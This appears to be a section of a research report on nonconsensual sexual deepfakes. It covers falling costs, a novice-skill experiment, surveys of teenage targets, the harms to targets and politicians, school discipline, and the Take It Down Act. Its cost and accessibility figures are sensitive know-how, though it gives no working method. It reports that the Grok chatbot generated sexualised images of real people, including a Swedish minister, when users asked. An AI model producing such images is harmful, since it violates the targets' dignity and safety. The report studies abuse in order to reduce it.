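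The oldest price figures date from the summer of 2019, when Ajder and colleagues at the detection company Deeptrace searched the web for tools, websites and individual sellers. Ajder acknowledged that they had largely skipped the dark web and looked at little beyond the English-speaking internet, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. A year later the company, by then called Sensity, investigated a nudification bot on Telegram (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, *Automating Image Abuse*, 2020). Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues tested skill by asking students to make a fake video (*Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, 2023).

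The table lists these figures alongside some from earlier sections. Skill and hardware refer to what a person needs to make or obtain a fake, which is very little when a seller or website does the work.

| Year | Fake | Price | Time | Source material | Skill | Hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Face-swap video from a website | From $2.99 | Two days on one site | 250 photos on one site | Uploading files | Nothing special | Weak: asking prices, Ajder and colleagues |
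| 2019 | Face-swap video from a hired maker | $30 | Not stated | Not stated | None | Nothing special | Weak: asking price, Ajder and colleagues |
| 2019 | Cloned voice from a hired maker | $10 per 50 words | Not stated | Not stated | None | Nothing special | Weak: asking price, Ajder and colleagues |
| 2019 | Fake nude from a desktop app | $50 once | 30 seconds | One photo | Installing an app | Home computer | Fair: the app's own website, Ajder and colleagues |
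| 2020 | Fake nude from a Telegram bot | Free, or about 12.5 cents without a watermark | Short wait | One photo | Sending a photo | Phone | Good: the bot's price list, Ajder and colleagues |
| 2023 | Talking video made by a student | Mostly free tools | Two hours | Three hours of video | Some computing or media courses | Home computer, free cloud computing | Good but small: experiment, Mehta and colleagues |
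| Up to 2023 | Sexual celebrity video from a hired maker | $87.50 on average | Half an hour to a week in two orders | Often thousands of photos | None | Nothing special | Fair: 58 forum posts, Han and colleagues |
| 2024 | Fake nude from a website | $0.31 on average | From 15 seconds | One photo | Uploading a photo | Nothing special | Good: prices on 19 websites, Gibson and colleagues |
| 2024 | Person-specific model | Not stated | 15 minutes in one tutorial | From 20 photos | Following a tutorial | 24 GB of graphics memory | Fair: uploaders' own accounts, Hawkins and colleagues |
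| Late 2025 | Sexualised picture from Grok | Free | Not measured | One photo, often already posted | Writing a sentence | Phone | Good: images collected from X, Fontana and colleagues |

### Still images were cheap by 2020

The desktop app in the table appeared in June 2019. It was free to download, but a large watermark covered each picture unless the user paid $50. Its creators withdrew it within days, after a news story brought more visitors than their servers could handle, and sold it in July for $30,000. In the sale listing, they claimed 95,464 active users for June, a number they had reason to exaggerate. If the figure is accurate, the buyer paid about 31 cents per user for the whole business, and the software could serve any number of new users. Other people had already copied it, and two new websites offered what they called an improved version for $1 a photo or $20 a month.

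The Telegram bot launched that same July. It probably ran an open-source copy of the app on the operator's own servers, so users needed only a phone. Free pictures were watermarked, and users had to wait for them. For 100 roubles, about $1.50, a user got 12 "premium coins" that removed the watermark and the wait. If one coin covered one picture, an unwatermarked fake nude cost about 12.5 cents. By the end of July 2020, channels linked to the bot had published 104,852 pictures.

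Images were therefore already very cheap two years before Stable Diffusion was released, and they have not clearly become cheaper since. The 2024 websites charged more on average than the bot had, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 range of 10 to 50 cents includes the bot's price. Falling computing costs make little difference because marketing and profit already made up most of the price.

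The quality of the fakes has improved. The Verge reported in 2020 that most of the bot's pictures were obviously fake, with smeared or pixelated flesh, although some could easily pass for real. The bot also worked only on women and could only undress them, while many later websites sold sexual scenes. Use has grown since 2020 mainly for reasons other than price, such as better pictures, more websites and heavier advertising.

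### The $87.50 video and the 64-cent image

Gibson and colleagues compare the average price of $87.50 on MrDeepFakes with 64 cents for a picture from a nudification website, and describe the difference as a collapse in both barriers and price. The MrDeepFakes price is about 137 times as high, or 282 times as high using the 31-cent average from their full study.

The claim about the barriers is right, but the ratio compares a commissioned video with an automated still, so it overstates how far the price of each has fallen. Fake nudes cost $1 in 2019, about three times the 2024 average, and did not cost $87.50 before the websites arrived. A video like those on the forum now costs more than 64 cents.

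Video prices are harder to compare over time. The table shows them rising from between $2.99 and $30 in 2019 to $87.50 by 2023, but this is probably because the 2019 videos were shorter or cruder and forum buyers were paying for ambitious work. Volkert and Ajder could not tell whether some of the early websites were automated or whether employees ran free software by hand behind an automated-looking page.

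The closest thing to a like-for-like series comes from companies that sell general-purpose generation to software developers. A copy of an older Google price list, kept by the software company Apidog and probably from 2025, gives 35 cents a second for video. Google's 2026 price is $17.50 per million tokens, the units it bills in, and a second of video takes 5,792 tokens:

5,792 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = about 10 cents

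The price of a five-second clip has fallen 71 per cent, from $1.75 to 51 cents, although the two prices are for different models.

The price of still images has fallen less. OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for its 2025 image model, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, and charges $30 for the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*. That is a 25% drop from a price that started at roughly two cents an image.

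### What novices managed in two hours

Mehta and colleagues measured the skill a maker needs, which price leaves out, in work they also published as *Can Deepfakes be created on a whim?*. They recruited university students who had taken courses in computing or visual effects and asked them to make a video of an ordinary person, a member of the research team, speaking a sentence that somebody else had recorded. Each student received three hour-long videos of him facing the camera.

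In the first round, 39 students had two hours and could use any tool they found. Nine of them (23.1 per cent) produced a complete fake with picture and voice, and 20 produced neither. In the second round, 29 of the same students had another two hours with tools and tutorials that the researchers had chosen. Seventeen (58.6 per cent) produced a complete fake.

Better tools explain only part of this improvement, because the students had practised and the ten who did not return may have been the least able. But even if all ten had come back and failed, 17 of the 39 students would have succeeded, which is 44 per cent and nearly double the first result. Much of the difficulty in the first round had been finding a suitable program and getting it to run, and half of the 28 requests for help in that round were about debugging.

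These results also allow a rough estimate of labor costs. The first round took 78 hours for nine videos, or 8.7 hours each, and the second took 58 hours for 17, or 3.4 hours each. At $20 an hour, the rate used earlier for the target's time, the labor for each video cost about $173 in the first round, roughly twice the forum's average price, and $68 in the second.

None of the results was convincing. Five people examined the videos, knowing that some might be fake. In the first round, they found that only 15 per cent of the videos had speech even vaguely in sync with the lips, and that no voice was similar to the target's. In the second, they thought the pictures looked realistic with the sound off, but the voice was only vaguely like the target's and went out of sync in places.

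Detection software did worse than the study's summary suggests. It labelled 53.3 per cent of the fakes as fake and 26.7 per cent as suspicious, which the summary combines into 80 per cent classified as fake. It passed the other 20 per cent. In the second round it labelled every video suspicious.

The experiment could overestimate or underestimate what ordinary people could do in 2023. Most people have not studied computing, and few makers of fakes have three hours of footage of their target looking straight into a camera. But a maker with a grudge can spend more than two hours on a fake, and many students said they would have succeeded with more time.

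Commercial services soon removed most of the steps that had stopped the students. In Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023), a reporter sent a company a two-minute video and could then type words for a video double to speak. The company offered this to people who wanted to copy themselves, so it is evidence about skill, not abuse. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the company's public counter was rising by 111 million videos a year. Most of these were presumably ordinary business videos, but they show how many people can now do what 30 of the 39 students could not finish in two hours.

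### What one more fake costs in 2026

Few operators publish what an abusive fake costs them to make. The prices that mainstream companies charge for harmless images, video and speech are a rough substitute, because the computing is similar. However, these companies prohibit synthetic NCII, and their prices include profit and development costs.

Segmind's *GPT Image 2 Pricing* lists charges for still images that the reseller measured in April 2026. *AVE-Compass* (2026), a test of systems that edit picture and sound together, gives video prices for Google's model and another mainstream model. OpenAI and Google both sell live synthetic speech by the minute.

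| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One still image | $0.01 to $0.15, depending on quality | Segmind |
| Five seconds of 720p video | $0.51 to $0.76 | Google and *AVE-Compass* |
| One minute of 720p video | $6.08 to $9.12 | Calculated from the row above |
| One minute of synthetic speech | $0.018 to $0.05 | Google and OpenAI |

At these rates, a minute of video costs 10 to 14 times less than the forum's average order, and five minutes cost only two to three times less. The gap may be wider, because a face swap changes part of an existing video, which should take less computing than generating every frame.

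The price of fake speech appears to have fallen the most. In 2019, sellers asked $10 for 50 words, or about $30 a minute at 150 words a minute. The 2026 prices are 600 to 1,700 times lower, but they are for a stock voice, while the 2019 sellers copied a particular person's voice. Even if cloning a chosen voice cost ten times OpenAI's rate, a minute would still be 60 times cheaper than in 2019. The size of the fall is very uncertain because the 2019 figure is only an asking price.

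Someone who makes fakes on their own hardware pays mainly for electricity. Coignion and colleagues cite a measurement of about 90 watt-hours for a short video, nearly 30 times the energy of an image. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a video costs about 1.4 cents and an image about a twentieth of a cent.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing needed to make 75,000 to 150,000 fake nudes in 50 to 100 days, a scenario modelled on the 2019 app, and found that consumer hardware could do it. That pace is one image every half a minute to two minutes, and 100,000 images would take about $45 of electricity at the rate above. He did not simulate the quality of the pictures. Hardly any harasser wants 100,000 of them, so the result matters more for someone running a service.

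Video will probably keep getting cheaper. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts the yearly fall in the price of computing on graphics processors at 30 to 41 per cent, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. If video prices fell at the same rate, Google's 51-cent clip would cost 10 to 17 cents after three years. Coignion and colleagues expect sharper and longer videos to use up such savings, and in their main scenario the energy per video rises almost ninefold by 2030. A harasser satisfied with 2026 quality would still pay less.

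### Asking prices on the darknet

Kaspersky's *20k for a one-minute video* (2023) reports darknet prices of $300 to $20,000 a minute, which do not fit this trend. It also reports that demand exceeded supply, whereas Volkert and Ajder had found very little demand on the darknet three years earlier. The market may have grown in between, but Kaspersky does not say how many posts it read or what a typical price was.

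These are also advertised prices, which can differ greatly from what people pay. Suppose one seller offers a video for $50 every morning and sells it that evening, while another seller's $20,000 offer goes unsold all year. A researcher who checks at noon on any day sees two offers with an average price of $10,025, although every sale was for $50. Advertised prices can also be too low, because a scammer who never intends to deliver can advertise any price, which is one reason to distrust the $2.99 video of 2019.

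Kaspersky's price range is still a useful sign of what some sellers thought a convincing fake was worth, since a single victim of a cryptocurrency scam could lose from $1,000 to $460,000.

### What has not become cheap

Attention has become scarcer relative to the number of fakes. Coignion and colleagues estimate that specialised services will generate about 7.2 billion videos in 2026, or nearly 20 million a day, and viewers do not have more hours to watch them. A fake of a private person interests few strangers, but a harasser usually wants to reach people who know the target, and a classmate is already in group chats with them. Grok gave strangers similar access by posting its pictures under the target's own posts. The difficulty of finding an audience therefore protects people mainly from strangers who have no way to reach those who know the target.

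Someone who makes a fake and keeps it to himself can easily stay anonymous. Gibson and colleagues conclude that customers of some nudification websites can be "practically anonymous from end to end". Many probably don't bother to hide their identity, since 12 of the 20 sites let customers sign in with a Google account, which can be traced to a real person. Using the fake against somebody is riskier, because it has to be sent from some account and often only a few people have both the original photo and a reason to hurt the target.

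Fakes that pass a quick check are cheap to make. Puri cites two experiments in which people recognised fake faces and synthetic speech only about 60 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, even though the generators were small and old. But the participants judged files without any context. A head teacher who receives a recording of a teacher can ask who made it, when, and whether the teacher was there. Newer generators produce better voices and pictures, but a forger still has to make the story fit what other people know.

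Careful work also still took time in Mehta and colleagues' experiment. The student who did best against the detection software altered the target's lip movements in an ordinary video editor, which the researchers call extremely time-consuming. The best of the four detection programs scored the video 7 out of 100, where 100 means fake, but the human examiners judged none of that round's videos realistic.

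## Classmates and politicians: who is targeted and what it costs them

When a good fake took thousands of photographs and weeks of practice, makers mostly chose famous people. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that 94 per cent of the targets of deepfake pornography worked in entertainment. A nudification site needs only one photo, and almost anyone can supply one of somebody they know, so these sites should have led makers to target private people too.

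The best evidence on who is targeted comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Of the 586 who had seen sexual content they believed AI had made, 64 per cent had seen celebrities in it and 24 per cent had seen themselves or people they knew. But of the 231 who had made such content or knew somebody who had, 63 per cent said it depicted themselves or people they knew, and 35 per cent said it depicted celebrities.

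Both results can be true, because a fake of a film star may reach millions of viewers while a fake of a classmate may never leave a group chat. Counts from public websites such as MrDeepFakes have the same bias towards the famous. The 63 per cent figure needs some discounting, since 22 per cent of the group mentioned content of themselves. Thirty-six per cent mentioned friends, peers or other acquaintances, about the same share as mentioned celebrities, and 27 per cent mentioned current or former partners.

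### Cases in schools

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudification app on social media photos of more than 30 girls at the school. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) reports that the district said it had provided group counselling for the year group. Only one boy was suspended, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys who had made the images.

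Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* introduces a map, made with Wired, of 88 such incidents in 28 countries. Daffalla and colleagues give the map's totals as 90 schools and over 600 students, perhaps from a different date. These figures average about seven students per incident, which is too low because many of the news reports behind the map don't include the number of students targeted.

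The map also omits cases that no journalist heard about. In South Korea in 2024, the discovery of a network of Telegram chat rooms revealed victims, some of them teachers, in more than 500 schools, according to *My body is not your Porn*. American teachers also report that they and their colleagues are nearly as likely as students to appear in sexual deepfakes, according to 404 Media's *Schools are failing to protect students from non-consensual deepfakes, report shows*.

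In a British survey, two in five school heads said they had experienced the misuse or manipulation of pupils' images, or an attempt at blackmail with them (Lucas, 2026, *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*). That figure covers ordinary photographs as well as fakes, so at most two in five had dealt with a fake.

### How common it is

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline. It surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said they had been targets of deepfake pornography. Most later surveys cover teenagers. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, published *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) draws on household surveys in 11 countries. The Center for Democracy & Technology's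 *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) covers schools. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) reports the highest figure by far.

| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Over 16,000 people in ten countries | Being a target of deepfake pornography | 2.2% |
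| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | Someone making deepfake nudes of them | 6% of the teenagers |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | "has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" | 4% |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever seeing AI sexual content of themselves | 11% of those who had seen any, about 5% of everyone |
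| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Sexual deepfakes of them in the past year | 4% in some countries |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | A naked AI image of them made without permission | 36.3% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, summer 2024 | 1,316 American high school students | Hearing of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school in 2023–24 | 15% |

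Two American surveys that asked different questions both found that roughly one teenager in 20 or 25 had been targeted. UNICEF found the same rate within a single year in some countries, and estimates that at least 1.2 million children were targeted that year across the 11 countries it studied.

Four per cent of 657 is only about 26 teenagers, and if 2 per cent of the sample ticked "yes" as a joke or by mistake, half of the 26 would not be targets. The survey could just as easily have missed targets. A target may not know about the fake, and 13 per cent of the teenagers Thorn surveyed were unsure whether they had ever seen a deepfake nude of another young person.

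In two surveys, boys were more likely than girls to say that somebody had made deepfake nudes of them, although girls are the targets in nearly every known school case. The shares were 5 per cent of boys and 2 per cent of girls in Thorn's 2025 survey, and Common Sense Media's figures work out at about 6 and 3 per cent. Neither question mentions consent, so the answers may include consensual images, and boys in the Common Sense survey were more likely than girls to have made such content of themselves. Extortion may also explain some of the boys' answers. In Thorn's survey, 6 per cent of teenage boys and the same share of teenage girls had faced threats to expose a sexual image of them, which could be real or fake. Girls may also be less likely to find out that such images of them exist.

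Steel's figure of 36.3 per cent is nine times Thorn's, and 55.3 per cent of his respondents said they had made at least one nudified image, including images of themselves. The 55.3 per cent is hard to believe, because only 44 per cent of Common Sense Media's sample, surveyed months later, had ever seen any AI sexual content.

Recruitment may explain the gap. Steel's survey company showed the consent form and the questions to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed. If families with some experience of the subject were much keener to take part, the survey would overstate the true rate. In the extreme case, where no child in the families that did not agree had been a target, the true rate would be 36.3 per cent of 10.6 per cent, or 3.9 per cent. Also, 264 of the 936 young people who agreed to start gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17 for which the company had recruited them, so some of the people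 answering may not have been the intended children. Steel used several checks against careless answers, but they do not correct for who volunteered.

Lakatos mentions a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said they had been targeted as minors. The survey may have similar problems, or Spain may be different.

A survey of what students have heard measures awareness of fakes, which can be far more common than being targeted. If boys make fakes of five girls in a school of 1,000, half a per cent of the students are targets, though all 1,000 may hear about it. But if 4 per cent of students were targets, that school would have 40 of them, and it would be strange for 85 per cent of students to have heard of none. One reason for the mismatch is that the school question covered a single year. Many fakes probably also stay on one person's phone, or come from strangers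 outside the school.

Surveys show no sign of a rise among American teenagers since 2024. Thorn's figure fell from 6 to 4 per cent, and Common Sense Media cites a later survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology in which 12 per cent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake connected with their school, down from 15 per cent a year earlier. Neither fall is firm evidence of a decline. Thorn's two samples differ, and a two-point change between samples of this size could easily be chance. Thorn's regular survey also recorded drops between 2024 and 2025 in almost every bad experience it measures, which suggests a change in who answered. Still, the lack of a rise is consistent with the prices, because fake nudes were already cheap in 2020 and the big change in who could make one came before these surveys began.

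### Who makes them, and why

In the ten-country survey, 1.8 per cent of respondents, or roughly 290 people, admitted to some part in abusing others with deepfake pornography. In both Thorn surveys, 2 per cent said they had made deepfake nudes of somebody else, about 24 people in the first and 13 in the second.

Common Sense Media found that 8 per cent of teenagers (11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls) had made sexual content, but its question also counted content showing invented characters. If these makers chose their subjects as the wider group of 231 described, about 36 per cent of them, or 3 per cent of all teenagers, had made sexual content of a friend, a peer or another acquaintance. That is close to Thorn's result. In Thorn's 2025 survey, more girls than boys admitted making fakes (3 against 1 per cent), the reverse of Common Sense Media's finding, but the survey found only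 13 makers, so this difference means very little.

Makers can be very young. Education Week (2025) mentions 14-year-old boys who made fake images of female classmates and shared them on Snapchat. It also reports Thorn's findings that more than half of makers had shared the images with friends or schoolmates, while 27 per cent had kept them to themselves. The sample was only about 24 people, so 27 per cent is six or seven of them.

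Sharing fakes with friends suggests a desire for *status among peers*. *My body is not your Porn* describes groups of men from the same school or community who collected photos of women they knew and made the images together. It argues that a picture becomes "obscene" through this joint activity, in which each man's comments and contributions invite more from the others. For each member, the others' approval is part of the benefit in the decision rule and also lowers the moral cost.

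People who keep the pictures private more plausibly want them out of sexual interest. Some sex workers see a commercial version of this, in which a customer makes a fake instead of paying for a real one.

Most of the cases in AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation based on 25 victims' accounts, involve revenge or control. A former girlfriend sent fake nudes of Annie, a Polish sex worker, to Annie's family. After a political argument, a colleague sent fake nudes to Kelly, a refugee in Turkey, and threatened to report Kelly to the authorities. The investigation concludes that people who make fake nudes mostly want to humiliate or take revenge and seldom act purely for sexual gratification.

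That conclusion probably reflects whom the investigator could interview. A woman learns about a fake when somebody sends it to her or uses it against her. If a man makes one for himself and tells nobody, his target doesn't know about it and can't describe it to an interviewer. Victims' accounts therefore overstate revenge as a motive, and surveys of people who admit making fakes probably understate it, because they may leave out their worst motives.

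### What targets lose

People interviewed by AlgorithmWatch describe harm to their peace of mind, housing and income. Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro whom X users targeted with Grok images in early 2026, wonders in every lift full of men whether they have seen the pictures. Annie's pictures showed parts of the house and neighbourhood, which eventually revealed the address, so Annie had to move and spent months in unstable housing. All the sex workers interviewed said they had lost income because they became afraid to advertise.

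Students targeted with fakes can withdraw from daily life or lose their place at school. Indicator reports that the parents of one girl told USA Today their daughter, previously "social and bubbly", had become reclusive and was afraid to go to the grocery shop. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

Fakes also affect people who have never been targeted. Two-thirds of the 1,314 teenagers Common Sense Media surveyed were at least somewhat worried about appearing in deepfakes without their consent. Of those, 23 per cent said they now posted fewer pictures and videos of themselves, and 9 per cent had deleted accounts. That makes about 200 teenagers who post less, roughly three times the number who had seen AI sexual content of themselves. Posting less is a small loss for each teenager, and for some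 it may be a sensible choice. But counts of targets leave it out, and the total loss grows with the number of people who could plausibly make a fake.

### Harm without belief

Julie and the police both knew her pictures were fake, and she said the police acted as if she "was overreacting because the photos were fake". Police told Laura, a British sex worker, that they could do little because an AI image could not be shown to be her. Neither woman's distress depended on anyone believing the images were real. In Thorn's first survey, 84 per cent of teenagers called deepfake nudes harmful. Their reasons included emotional distress (30 per cent) and reputational damage (29 per cent), according to Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*.

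Of these two harms, only reputational damage depends much on whether people believe the image is real, and people can still mock a girl over a picture they know is fake. Interviews show that serious harm occurs even when everyone knows the image is fake. Belief may well make the harm worse, but these studies did not compare targets whose pictures people believed with targets whose pictures they did not.

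Two popular remedies, labels that mark an image as AI-made and software that detects fakes, both correct the false belief that the image is real. If 60 pupils receive a fake nude of a classmate and a label convinces 54 of them that it is fake, she still has to sit in class with 60 people who have looked at it. Detection helps her more if a site uses it to block the picture before anybody sees it. It can also help a target persuade an employer or a relative that a picture is fake, as Annie, whose family received the pictures, might have wanted to do.

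Labels may do some harm if officials take "fake" to mean "not serious", as some teenagers already do. Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 23 per cent agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

### Politicians

Women in politics are a small group at high risk. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, published *Deepfake Pornography Goes to Washington*, a search of deepfake websites for members of the United States Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual fakes of 26 members, 25 of them women, or about one congresswoman in six. Several mentions can refer to the same image, so the 35,000 figure is a poor measure of how many fakes existed, but the count of members is more reliable.

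The congressional figure of one in six is more than seven times the 2.2 per cent in the ten-country survey, and the true gap is probably larger, because the congressional figure includes only fakes the researchers could find. Politicians are still a small share of all targets, about one in twenty in Fontana and colleagues' sample of Grok images. Cheaper fakes have added private targets without reducing the targeting of politicians.

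Politicians can defend themselves better than schoolchildren can. When a fake photo of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, on a bed in a chemise caused an uproar, she debunked it herself. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, also responded publicly after X users told Grok to undress her. If a fifteen-year-old told her school that a picture of her was fake, the main effect would be that more people looked at it.

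The public may have less sympathy for well-known targets, however. Daffalla and colleagues cite research in which people saw less harm and less criminality when the target was a celebrity. If the same leniency extends to politicians, voters may see sexual fakes as part of the job. Such fakes can then push women out of politics without changing anyone's opinion of their policies. Julie's case shows how close political and sexual harassment are, since the attacks on her began over her strong political opinions and later included nude pictures.

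### Cloned voices and staged threats

According to Education Week (2024), 40 per cent of American high school students surveyed knew of a deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and 15 per cent knew of a sexual one. At least a quarter of the students had therefore heard only of non-sexual fakes. Some of these were probably jokes about a teacher or a friend, and the survey does not show how many were meant to hurt. There is no good count of voice clones or staged threats used for harassment, so the evidence on them is limited to individual cases.

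In January 2024, a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and temporarily left the school. Baltimore County police concluded that the recording was an AI fake and charged the school's athletic director. The harm came from people believing the recording, and the analysis that exposed it as a fake helped the principal, although only after about three months.

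A staged threat works more like a sexual fake, in that it can harm a target who knows it is false. The New York Times reported in 2025 on Caitlin Roper, an Australian campaigner who received AI images of herself hanged and on fire. She knew they were fake, but they frightened her because someone had taken the trouble to imagine her death in detail. With AI, making such images takes almost no effort.

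### Punishing and persuading would-be makers

South Korea responded to its scandal with prosecutions, but schools elsewhere deal with many deepfake makers themselves. K-12 Dive reports that 71 per cent of American teachers said their school had responded to students caught sharing sexual deepfakes by suspending them for more than three days, expelling them or referring them to the police. Only 11 per cent of teachers had heard of such a case at their school, so the 71 per cent may come from little more than a hundred answers.

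Suspension is a weak deterrent if the school rarely catches anyone. Suppose a boy would pay $500 to avoid a suspension. If the school catches one maker in 1,000, his expected penalty is 50 cents, and if it catches one in 100, the penalty is $5. Most of the 600 hypothetical makers who would make a free fake value it at less than $5, so the school could deter them with its existing punishment if they believed they had even a one in 100 chance of being caught.

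Schools depend on students to tell someone about fakes, but only 13 per cent of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content said they would be comfortable talking to a school counsellor or teacher about it. Harsh punishment may make students more reluctant to speak up. One 14-year-old in Thorn's 2025 survey said he preferred blocking people to reporting them because whoever reports is "a snitch". Nearly four in five minors said anonymity would make them more likely to report someone to a platform, and schools could offer it too. Expelling a target, as the Louisiana school did, discourages other girls from coming forward.

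Experts quoted in Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argue that punishing people who make fakes has taken priority over preventing them and helping victims. Prevention usually means lessons. Of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 82 per cent already thought that making it without permission should be illegal, so a lesson that only repeats the law would teach them little. Lessons could do more to reach the 23 per cent who think nobody gets hurt, for instance by using targets' own accounts.

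Many schools teach something else or nothing. In the Common Sense survey, 44 per cent of teenagers said school had taught them "nothing" about identifying fake or AI-made content. Better lessons on spotting fakes would help against forged recordings but do little for the target of a fake nude. Teachers also need to know the subject, and *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports new survey data showing that many educators do not know the risks well. Steel recommends starting before age 13 because he found no difference in use between 13- and 17-year-olds, though his sample makes this weak support. None of these surveys tested whether a lesson changes what students do.

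Some schools could also publish fewer photographs of pupils. Fewer than half of the British heads said that their process for getting consent to use pupils' images addressed deepfakes. Taking portraits off a public website may hinder a stranger who wants to blackmail a pupil, but a classmate can still photograph the pupil with a phone.

Warning messages are meant to reach people at the moment they look for a tool or an image. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) tested them on a decoy website that offered men free pornography in return for uploading sexual images of women. Fewer men tried to upload when they saw a warning first. The experiment measured real behaviour, which is rare in this field, but it could not show whether the men who turned back went to another site.

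Warnings should work best on people who only slightly want a fake. In the invented thousand, a nuisance worth 60 cents halved the number of makers when fakes were free. These people are hard to reach, however. Of the few makers in Thorn's first survey, 71 per cent had found their tools on social media and 53 per cent through a search engine. But search results supplied only a quarter of visits to the ten busiest nudification sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied. A warning in a search engine could therefore reach many beginners but would miss most people who already have a preferred site. Social networks could show the same warning, though some of them earn money from the advertisements that lead to these tools.

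## Closing a hub and making publication a crime

Schools can punish only their own pupils, but in spring 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish sexual fakes of real people. The Take It Down Act was almost certain to become law once the House of Representatives passed it on 28 April, because the Senate had already approved it and President Trump had said he would sign it. MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for such fakes, shut down on about 5 May, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. Trump signed the Act on 19 May.

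The provider may have acted because of the bill, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that nobody has confirmed a link. That one provider's decision ended a site that had lasted seven years.

### What the Act makes a crime

The Act covers anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. It applies to real images and to "digital forgeries", which are intimate images created or altered with AI or other software. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, describes seven offences, four for publishing and three for threatening to publish, with separate rules for real and forged images and for adults and minors.

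To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the target did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher meant to harm her or that publication did harm her, including psychologically. A fan who thinks of his fakes as a tribute can therefore be guilty if they harm her. If the target is a minor, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone.

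The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the target is an adult and three if the target is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the target is a minor. Courts can also confiscate property used to commit a publishing offence, a power the government later used to seize websites. The Act also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, a duty that began a year after the Act became law.

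These offences leave out much of the harassment described in earlier sections. A man who makes a fake but keeps it to himself has not published it, and the law does not cover non-sexual fakes, such as the recording of the Maryland principal. Congress also did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that sending an image to one person is not publishing it. At least one federal court has read the word more broadly in another part of the same statute, where it held that direct messages on Twitter counted. Many school cases could depend on this question, because a boy often sends a fake to one or two friends first.

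### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the vote and the closure together reduced the posting of sexual fakes elsewhere. They used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison groups that the event should not have affected. Comparing posts before and after would not have been enough, because a forum can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons.

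In an invented example, a forum's section for fakes gets 100 posts one week and 110 the next. Its amateur section gets 80 and then 100, and its section for models gets 120 both weeks. Neither matches the fakes section, but their average does, at 100 and 110. After a new law passes, the amateur section gets 100 posts and the models section 140, so their average predicts 120 for the fakes section without the law. If it actually gets 170, the estimated effect of the law is 50 extra posts. The real method weights the comparison sections so that their average follows the fakes section as closely as possible before the event.

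The researchers collected data for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, on three sites that host sexual fakes. They kept two of the names secret to avoid sending visitors there.

Website A is a forum with more than 2.7 million registered users. Its fakes section allows only fakes of adults who meet the site's definition of well known, so it was an obvious place for MrDeepFakes members to go. Website B hosts user-uploaded pictures, and its relevant categories are "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On the third site, 4chan, the researchers read 1,000 opening posts from a board for adult requests. They classed 86.1 per cent as requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private people whom posters described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

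| Site and section | What the researchers counted each week | Average difference from the estimate | Rank among the sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
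| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

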